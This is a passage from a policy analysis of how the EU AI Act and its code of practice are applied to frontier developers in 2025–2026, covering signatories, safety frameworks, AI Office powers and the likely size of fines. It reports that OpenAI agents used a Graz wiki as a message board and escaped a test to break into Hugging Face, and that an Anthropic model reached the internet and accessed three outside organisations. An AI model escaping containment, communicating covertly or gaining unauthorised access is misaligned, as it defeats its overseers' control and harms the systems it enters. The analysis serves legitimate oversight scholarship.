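The security rules require the company to defend the model against outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also guard against insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out of its systems. Measures include encryption, background checks on staff and a register of every stored copy of the model's parameters. The code does not list foreign governments as attackers, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them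 to attack.

A model is exempt from these security rules if an open-weight model is more capable, since a thief could download the better one instead. The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, so Haiku might already be exempt if that index is a fair measure of capability, though Anthropic's strongest models would not be.

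### What the AI Office receives

The company gives the AI Office a report on each model that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, which it would be unlikely to publish.

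An American developer may redact the report where American national security law requires it, so the US government could limit what the AI Office learns even from a fully cooperative company. The public gets at most a summary, which the company publishes only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The table sets out the main deadlines. The first comes from the Act and the rest from the code.

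| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets the systemic-risk condition, or the company learns that it will | notify the Commission | 2 weeks |
| The company is preparing to release the model | approve its framework | 4 weeks after notification and 2 weeks before release |
| The company approves its framework | give the AI Office the full text | 5 business days |
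| Release in the EU | give the AI Office the model report | by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| The model remains among the company's most capable | update the report | usually every 6 months |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | send a first incident report | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | send a first incident report | 5 days |
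| A person's death | send a first incident report | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | send a first incident report | 15 days |

The company can release the model without the AI Office's approval. The office may receive the full report on launch day or three weeks later, when many Europeans are already using the model. The framework arrives earlier, but it describes the company's general policy and may not include the new model's test results. The code therefore helps officials learn about a model more than it helps them stop one in time.

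The deadlines for reporting incidents start when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but the company may have to revise its report on the model after one.

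### How experts and companies wrote the code

Article 56 required a code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the work on the safety and security chapter. Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 study of the Brussels effect in AI, was a vice-chair.

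Nearly 1,000 participants commented or joined discussions. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a notice from a network of European museums, puts the number at more than 1,400.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in 2025 that American technology companies had privileged access to the drafters and used it to weaken the text. The European Commission's announcements support the claim of privileged access. When the Commission released the third draft in March 2025, it offered model developers dedicated workshops, while the chairs only planned to invite civil society and businesses that use the models to additional workshops. The Act also gives developers a larger role in drawing up a code. The AI Office may invite them to take part, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process".

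The Commission says independent experts drafted the code of practice in a process open to many interests, and all participants could join the working group discussions. The chairs and vice-chairs also called themselves independent experts, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute.

It is harder to show that the companies' access weakened the code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 safety and security commitments and the final version has 10, but the final version still covers outside evaluation and incident reporting. Some of its protections are weak. For example, it mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture, although EU law protects whistleblowers separately. The drafters also had a reason to listen to developers, because a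 voluntary code has little effect if the leading companies refuse to sign it.

### Who signed

Most of the leading American developers signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories that August. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories. The companies no longer listed included Accexible, which had still been there in April 2026. No leading frontier developer that signed the full code had left.

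| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code: large American companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow |
| Signed the whole code: others | Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, WRITER, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
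| Notable absences | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai |

The safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so the number of signatories overstates its reach. It matters more that Moonshot and Z.ai have not signed, because they make some of the strongest open-weight models.

Elon Musk's xAI said it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the Act and the code, especially on copyright. xAI must prove in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

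Meta rejected the whole code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code adds requirements that are not in Article 55, such as outside evaluators and a division of responsibilities among executives. But Article 55 requires in general terms that developers carry out state-of-the-art evaluation and reduce systemic risk, so Meta would have to show that it can do both without such measures.

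Companies that signed the code of practice were likely to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines than those that did not, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Meta's refusal has become more important as its models have improved. In October 2026 the company said its new model, Muse Wonder, had reached the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta did not say whether it would publish the model's weights. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 applies whether the weights are open or closed, and the AI Office will have to judge a compliance method that Meta designed itself.

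## Whether European rules have changed company practice and foreign laws

In August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Crum thought it was too early to test whether the Act was setting a worldwide standard. By late 2026 there is some evidence, but most of it concerns what companies and governments write in their documents. There is less evidence that developers train or release their models differently.

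### How many companies cite the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, has counted how many companies cite the AI Act in their public documents. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reported in July 2026 that the Foundation considered the Act's influence visible but "not yet broad-based". That influence was strongest among companies with the most commercial reason to follow EU rules.

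Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) describes the underlying data, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Researchers chose mainly the largest companies in each sector, aimed for about 60 per cent from developed markets, and added some that investors nominated. They used a language model to process annual reports, policies and web pages, and instructed it to record an answer only where the text was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries.

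Only 13 per cent of the companies said they followed any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent named the AI Act and 12 per cent named the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Hajdari reports that 47 per cent of the companies naming the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

That last figure sounds impressive, but it describes a small group. Thirteen per cent of the sample is about 386 companies, of which about 205 named the Act, and about 96 of those were from outside the EU. The sample contains at least 2,296 non-EU companies, so at most about 4 per cent of them named the Act, compared with at least 16 per cent of EU companies. American companies made up 35 per cent of the non-EU group, or about 34 companies. (One page of the Foundation's report puts the share following any framework at 28.7 per cent, but the same page says that nearly nine in ten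 companies name none, so 13 per cent is almost certainly right.)

Non-EU companies that cite the EU AI Act do better than EU companies on board oversight and on having a clear AI plan, according to Hajdari. But the study covers a single year and has no baseline from before the Act, so it can't show that any company changed its practices. Well-organised companies are likely both to have a board committee and to keep track of foreign laws, whether or not one leads to the other.

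*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, raises a more basic objection. It argues that what matters is whether people can challenge harmful results, and that a mention in a company policy does not show this. The Foundation's own data give this objection some support. Of all the companies sampled, 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

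Most of the sample consists of companies that use AI, such as utilities, mining companies and property firms. When they cite the Act, they are probably referring to its rules for particular uses, such as hiring and credit. The study therefore provides little evidence about frontier developers.

Two other sources look more directly at developers, and neither finds much effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies still use the vocabulary of the EU's privacy law, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Mistral was the only developer to cite the Act. Companies would not normally discuss catastrophic risk in a privacy policy, so this is weak evidence.

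The training-data summaries that the Act requires are a better test. Tech Policy Press reported in 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duty, that some large developers had published only a paragraph or two. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, in October 2025 that major American companies were obeying the Act because Europe was such a large and profitable market (Hersey, 2025, *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says*). For this duty at least, access to the market was not enough to make companies comply without enforcement.

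### Safety frameworks before and after the code

Frontier developers had written safety frameworks well before the EU required them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to publish such frameworks, assess and reduce severe risks, and protect their models from theft. They also pledged to hold back any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

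*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from the frontier model evaluator METR, compared the company policies that existed that August. Companies already intended to test for a model's full capabilities before release, during training and after release, and to explore outside oversight. The code of practice later included all of these measures.

The companies stress this continuity. Anthropic said the frameworks required by the code build on its own policy, and OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presents signing as a way to reinforce measures the company had pioneered. The dates support both claims, although companies have an obvious interest in presenting a legal duty as their own idea.

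Developers have also changed their frameworks since the code appeared. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table lists the index's main observations on six of these companies and each one's position on the code.

| Company | Position on the code | Added or present by mid-2026 | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
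| Anthropic | signed | commitments to third-party audits | promise to pause on its own became a promise to consider it, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | signed | broader framework, wide range of outside testing | may adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | signed | manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment | earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | refused | more detail on how harm could happen | pause commitments |
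| xAI | signed safety chapter only | updated framework, with little on who decides | none noted |
| Mistral | signed | no published framework | not applicable |

Signing the code does not reliably indicate that a company has a good framework. Meta expanded its framework even though it refused to sign. Mistral signed but has not published a framework. It may have given one to the AI Office in confidence, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

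Manipulation is the best candidate for a specifically European effect, because the code makes it one of the four risks that signatories must address, while the American state laws leave it out. Google DeepMind, a signatory, has added manipulation to its framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta, which refused to sign the code, does not test for it. This is what one would expect if the code had an effect, but two companies are a very small sample, and Google may have had other reasons. Anthropic's description of the framework it wrote for California lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation.

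The loosening is easier to document. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, after the EU's duties had begun to apply, since version 2.2 was still current in late 2025. The code allowed this change because signatories set their own limits on risk. GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse.

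Developers have also begun to separate what the law requires from what they do voluntarily. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a document on how it meets new legal requirements, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. A company with two documents can weaken the voluntary one without changing the legal one. European law sets a minimum that may still prevent larger cutbacks, but this effect is almost impossible to observe.

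The code asks for clearly more independent checking than the Seoul commitments did, but by June 2026 this had led to little visible change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and they criticised outside testing paid for by the developer. The quality of safety frameworks was also generally low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would reach 54 per cent. That is three times the median, which is therefore about 18 per cent. Both assessments predate the start of enforcement in August 2026, so the next round of grades will be a fairer test of the code's effect.

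### Why the cause is hard to establish

It is unclear from the timing of companies' new frameworks whether the code influenced them. The final code came out on 10 July 2025. In a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the versions then in force date from April for OpenAI, May for Anthropic, 14 July for Meta, and August and September for xAI and Google DeepMind. Drafts of the code had been public for months, so even the versions that predate the final text could reflect it. Meta's framework came out after the code, but the company rejected the code that same month.

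American law is a second possible cause. California passed a frontier AI law in September 2025 that requires much the same document as the EU code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California law and its public summary under the EU code. If either law disappeared, OpenAI would still have to publish something very similar.

The code and company policies have also influenced each other. Companies wrote policies, the code's drafters borrowed from them, and the code then became a reference for new policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on earlier company practice. A developer that uses it today is following a European text in which many of the ideas came from California.

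### Frontier AI laws in American states

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers developments up to June 2026 and compares both laws with the EU code, other state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce them.

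The details differ more, as the table shows.

| | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | over 10^26 operations, if the developer has revenue of at least $500 million | same as California |
| Publication of the framework | summary, where necessary | required, with redactions | required, with redactions |
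| Outside evaluation | required, with exceptions | optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger |
| Large-scale manipulation | covered | not covered | not covered |
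| Protection for whistleblowers | under a separate EU law | yes | no |

The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the American threshold and about fifteen more were between that and the EU's lower threshold. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their computing figures secret. The American laws also define catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, the two states are stricter than the EU about publication. Illinois has also gone further than the code on outside evaluation by approving a bill that makes it compulsory.

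CSIS doubts that these resemblances are a Brussels effect. It traces the states' computing threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order and notes that EU negotiators used the same order as a benchmark. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which informed the debate on SB 53. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote that report and was also a vice-chair for the EU code. Yoshua Bengio supported the vetoed bill and soon afterwards began work on the code's safety chapter. The same few companies lobbied in both California and the EU.

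CSIS calls this "coevolution". The term fits the evidence better than the idea that Europe exported its rules. Anthropic's account is compatible with it, saying that voluntary company policies helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the code. CSIS has a reason to play down Europe's part, because it wants Washington to build on the state laws and describing them as European would not help. But Laura Caroli, one of the paper's two authors, works for a political group in the European Parliament and has no obvious motive to deny Europe credit.

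The later state bills have mainly followed California. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models and required outside audits. New York dropped both provisions and adopted California's thresholds. Massachusetts rewrote its pending bill along the same lines. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law that had the same core duties and would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS regards the state laws as the template for the draft, so any European influence on it was at best indirect.

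### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, looks more like the EU's law. It covers AI across the whole economy, places extra duties on "high-impact" uses, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. CCC, an American copyright licensing organisation, describes it as "seemingly inspired by the EU model", but CCC has no special knowledge of Korean lawmaking, and the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters copied the EU. The two laws are most alike in their rules for particular uses of AI, which matter less for frontier safety.

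Few other countries have come as close to matching the EU's AI Act. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Peru has passed two AI laws that echo the EU's, but analysts doubt it has the oversight to make them work. Many more countries have copied the EU's privacy law, but the AI Act is younger, so the gap may narrow.

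### European advice to Washington

Europe can also influence American rules by sharing what it has learned. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the federal government access to models before release, and officials had until 1 August to work out the framework. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reports that architects of the EU and British approaches saw whatever Washington chose as only a start.

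The advice in the Axios article comes from Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp and helped both the EU and the United States shape their approaches but is not an official of either. One lesson from the EU is to start with a particular threat, such as a biological attack. Researchers look at past cases and measure how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities before deciding whether the risk is systemic. Other lessons are to tie each test to such a scenario and to have several independent parties check the results, so that regulators don't depend on the company's own assessment. Axios also reports that the EU bases its risk thresholds on peer-reviewed science, while the United States relies mainly on standards set by industry.

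Nothing in this account suggests that American officials took the advice. The arrangement they chose in June resembles Britain's practice more than the EU's, because it depends on agreements with developers. By then the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

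## How the AI Office investigates and enforces

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to answer its questions, open their models to testing and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission's AI Office investigates and, unlike the American and British testing bodies, no longer needs developers' agreement.

### From questions to a recall

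The table lists the Commission's powers from mildest to most severe. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces them to four articles of the AI Act.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | demand documents and answers |
| Access to a model | 92 | test the model or appoint others to test it |
| Risk reduction | 93 | require the company to meet its duties or add safeguards |
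| Restriction or recall | 93 | require the company to limit, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Fine | 101 | charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company risks a fine if it gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, or if it refuses access to a model. The threat of a fine deters false answers only if officials can recognise them, which depends partly on their power to test the model.

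*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask, for that testing, for the source code, the model's parameters, the servers it runs on, and the means to inspect and change its state while it is running. They may ask for everything the company's own employees can access. The code of practice gives outside evaluators much less, since it requires access to versions of the model but not to its parameters or code.

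The Commission can also require a company to switch off logs that would record officials' tests. Otherwise the company could see which dangerous tasks officials tried and train its next model to pass them.

Officials can run the tests themselves or appoint independent experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers whether the person or organisation shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, or has had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one. A strict reading of these rules could exclude some of the most skilled testers, because developers often pay for outside testing.

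If answers or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It usually starts with a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In serious cases, the Commission can seek a recall. The American law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as a request, but a company that ignores it risks a fine. A recall applies only in the EU market.

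The implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, which is a first judgement made without a full investigation.

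This is the closest thing the EU has to a veto over a release, but it would be hard to use in time. The company's report on a new model may not arrive until launch day or later, so to act earlier, officials would need a warning from another source, such as an employee, an outside tester or another government. They would also need to suspect an infringement, although releasing a model without dealing with a known serious risk would probably count as one.

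Fines take longer. The Commission first opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission can impose a fine only after that, and must do so within five years of the conduct in question. Each step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The period also pauses while the company challenges a decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

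A developer therefore cannot escape a fine just by delaying the case. But a frontier model can lose its lead within months, so it may well be obsolete by the time the developer is fined.

### What a fine would cost a developer

For the invented developer from the discussion of the Brussels effect, with revenue of $40 billion a year and $6 billion of it from the EU, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. (The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.)

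Suppose the developer has built a new model but needs more time to test it properly. Older models stay on sale during the delay, so assume the company loses only a quarter of its usual sales. The table compares that loss with the maximum fine and with the much harsher case in which the developer has to withdraw all its models from the EU.

| Situation | Sales lost each month | Months until lost sales equal the maximum fine |
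|---|---|---|
| New model delayed in the EU only | $125 million | 9.6 |
| New model delayed worldwide | $833 million | 1.4 |
| All models withdrawn from the EU | $500 million | 2.4 |

A developer certain to pay the maximum fine would lose less money by delaying its European release for a few months. A worldwide delay, however, would cost more than the fine after about six weeks. Lost sales overstate the damage, since the company also saves the computing power it would have used to serve customers. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales, as in the earlier example, each period in the table becomes two and a half times as long.

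With a one in five chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty is $240 million. That equals the profit lost in almost five months of delay in Europe, or about three weeks of delay worldwide. If a company expects the Commission never to fine anyone, its only financial reason to delay is the risk of a recall.

A recall could be a greater threat than a fine, because the losses grow for as long as it lasts. But Europe depends on foreign models, so companies may doubt that the Commission would order one. A fine doesn't interrupt anyone's service, so the threat of one may be more believable.

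### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38.

Other counts differ slightly. A month earlier, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The figures probably differ because the sources counted on different dates and drew the line between teams differently. By any of these counts, a few dozen people supervise the safety of every frontier model sold in the EU.

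The office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. If everyone in its compliance and safety teams had worked only on the replies, there would have been about two people per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, an increase of about a quarter, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Outside scientists make up for part of the shortage. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel for renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, and no country has more than three members, according to the Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, who also helped write the code of practice, so the office can ask them how they meant it to work.

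The panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model that may pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must give the reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can respond by questioning the developer, evaluating the model, requiring safeguards or designating the model as posing systemic risk. The panel needs the support of only a third of its members to seek information, so a minority can start an inquiry.

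An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and panel members have other jobs. But their judgement may help in a dispute, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a warning from independent scientists than one from the AI Office's small staff.

The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists model testing and evaluation as part of his work.

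The same announcement introduced three channels for people outside the office to report violations or make complaints. People who work with AI companies can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. Anyone can use a third tool to complain about the AI systems that the office supervises.

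The whistleblower tool could matter most for frontier safety, because a developer's employees may know that a test went badly, or that managers overruled the safety staff, long before either appears in a report. A single tip could also help a small office decide what to investigate.

### The first requests and the recall warning

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's methods with the company. It described these as its preferred first tool, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and said they would continue, and might intensify, after its formal powers took effect. The Office could then use those powers if dialogue did not settle its concerns.

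The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the office had been very cooperative until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler considers them less simple than the title suggests. They showed that the office expected companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

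The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that some of the requests concerned safety and security while others concerned copyright and transparency. Accounts differ on who received them. According to Agence Europe, which Cornelißen cites, they went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Both accounts can be true if some of those developers were not yet in informal contact with the office.

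Article 55 of the Act also requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. Two days after OpenAI's statement, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came in time to be useful.

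On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. Regnier did not name a model or set a deadline, so his remarks were more a reminder of the Commission's powers than a threat to use them.

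### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was most concerned about two cases in which models had broken out of tests over the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both cases involve loss of control and cyber offence, two of the code's four compulsory risks.

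On 9 October Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel, which had called a special meeting on loss of control. She argued that existing EU rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She also said the office's requests covered three topics, starting with security and including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The same day, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks.

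In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named the three topics as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said, as quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She added that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act.

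In Dublin, she did not name any company. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

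The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including any that the public had not heard of. They also asked whether the breaches had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. The panel had contributed questions after its October meeting, less than three months after the AI Office gained its powers. The arrangement for using outside expertise was therefore working in at least one case.

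Officials could learn more from these questions than the companies had published. But the AI Office was seeking basic facts about the Hugging Face break-in some three months after OpenAI disclosed it in July. If a similar failure had left a model spreading across European networks, answers this late would have been useless for containing it.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, but lawyers dispute whether the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

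By 6 December, the Commission had used only the first power on its list. It had not opened proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the Act.

### Early penalties or more dialogue

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen to urge the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in suitable cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years.

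Touzet wanted the office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models. She saw cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. That period began on 2 August and ends between early November and early February. Proceedings opened in January would fall within it only if the longer estimate is correct.

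Criticism grew in the autumn. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted and that the Commission worked too slowly for AI. Uuk also reports on a New York Times investigation, which found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. According to Wilson Sonsini, the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency had also called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

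The Commission prefers what an official described to Soares as a "constructive dialogue" with developers, for practical reasons. The office has to learn how companies test their models before it can judge whether a test was adequate, and much of that knowledge exists only inside the companies. Engineers who expect a fine may let lawyers write their answers. Dialogue can also produce a fix in weeks, while a court case over a fine could take years.

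If EU judges annulled the first fine because the Commission had misread the Act or the technical evidence, other developers would have less reason to fear the next one. The Commission also has to consider possible American retaliation. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

The events of 2026 nevertheless suggest that the AI Office should not rely on dialogue alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code and were in close contact with the Commission, yet the documents they volunteered did not give the AI Office enough information. Some developers also published thin training-data summaries before enforcement began. Cooperation worked better with companies that already wanted to cooperate, and was less effective at getting companies to disclose facts that might embarrass them.

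Early in an investigation, the Commission can more easily justify formal requests and access to models than fines, which make more sense once it has established what happened and whether the Act covers it. These early steps give officials evidence for a later penalty, and the company can still negotiate while it responds. They also press the company to answer accurately, because the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer even if the incident itself broke no rule.

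The Commission has broadly followed this order with OpenAI and Anthropic, but slowly. It could have sent the formal questions about Hugging Face in early August, when it gained the power to do so. It could also have demanded access to the models involved while it waited for the written replies. Neither step would have required it to first decide that a company was guilty.

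## Where European law stops: models in testing, models kept in-house and downloadable models

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies will probably reply that the AI Act does not apply to models in testing. Constantin reports that lawyers already read the Act's research exemption this way. The Act is also hard to apply to models that a developer uses only in-house and models that anyone can download.

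### Models in testing

Article 2 defines what the Act covers. The current text, which *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, contains two exemptions for research:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

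OpenAI could rely on Article 2(8), because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and undergoing a cybersecurity test. The structure of the Act supports this defence. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment a product reaches the market. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before that moment (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

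The test may have become real-world testing once the agents reached real systems. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) argue that the research privilege ends when someone uses a system in a real environment with real data. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as a planned exercise outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An escape doesn't fit that description, but it would be odd if the Act bound a company that asked for permission to test in the real world and not one whose model reached real systems by accident.

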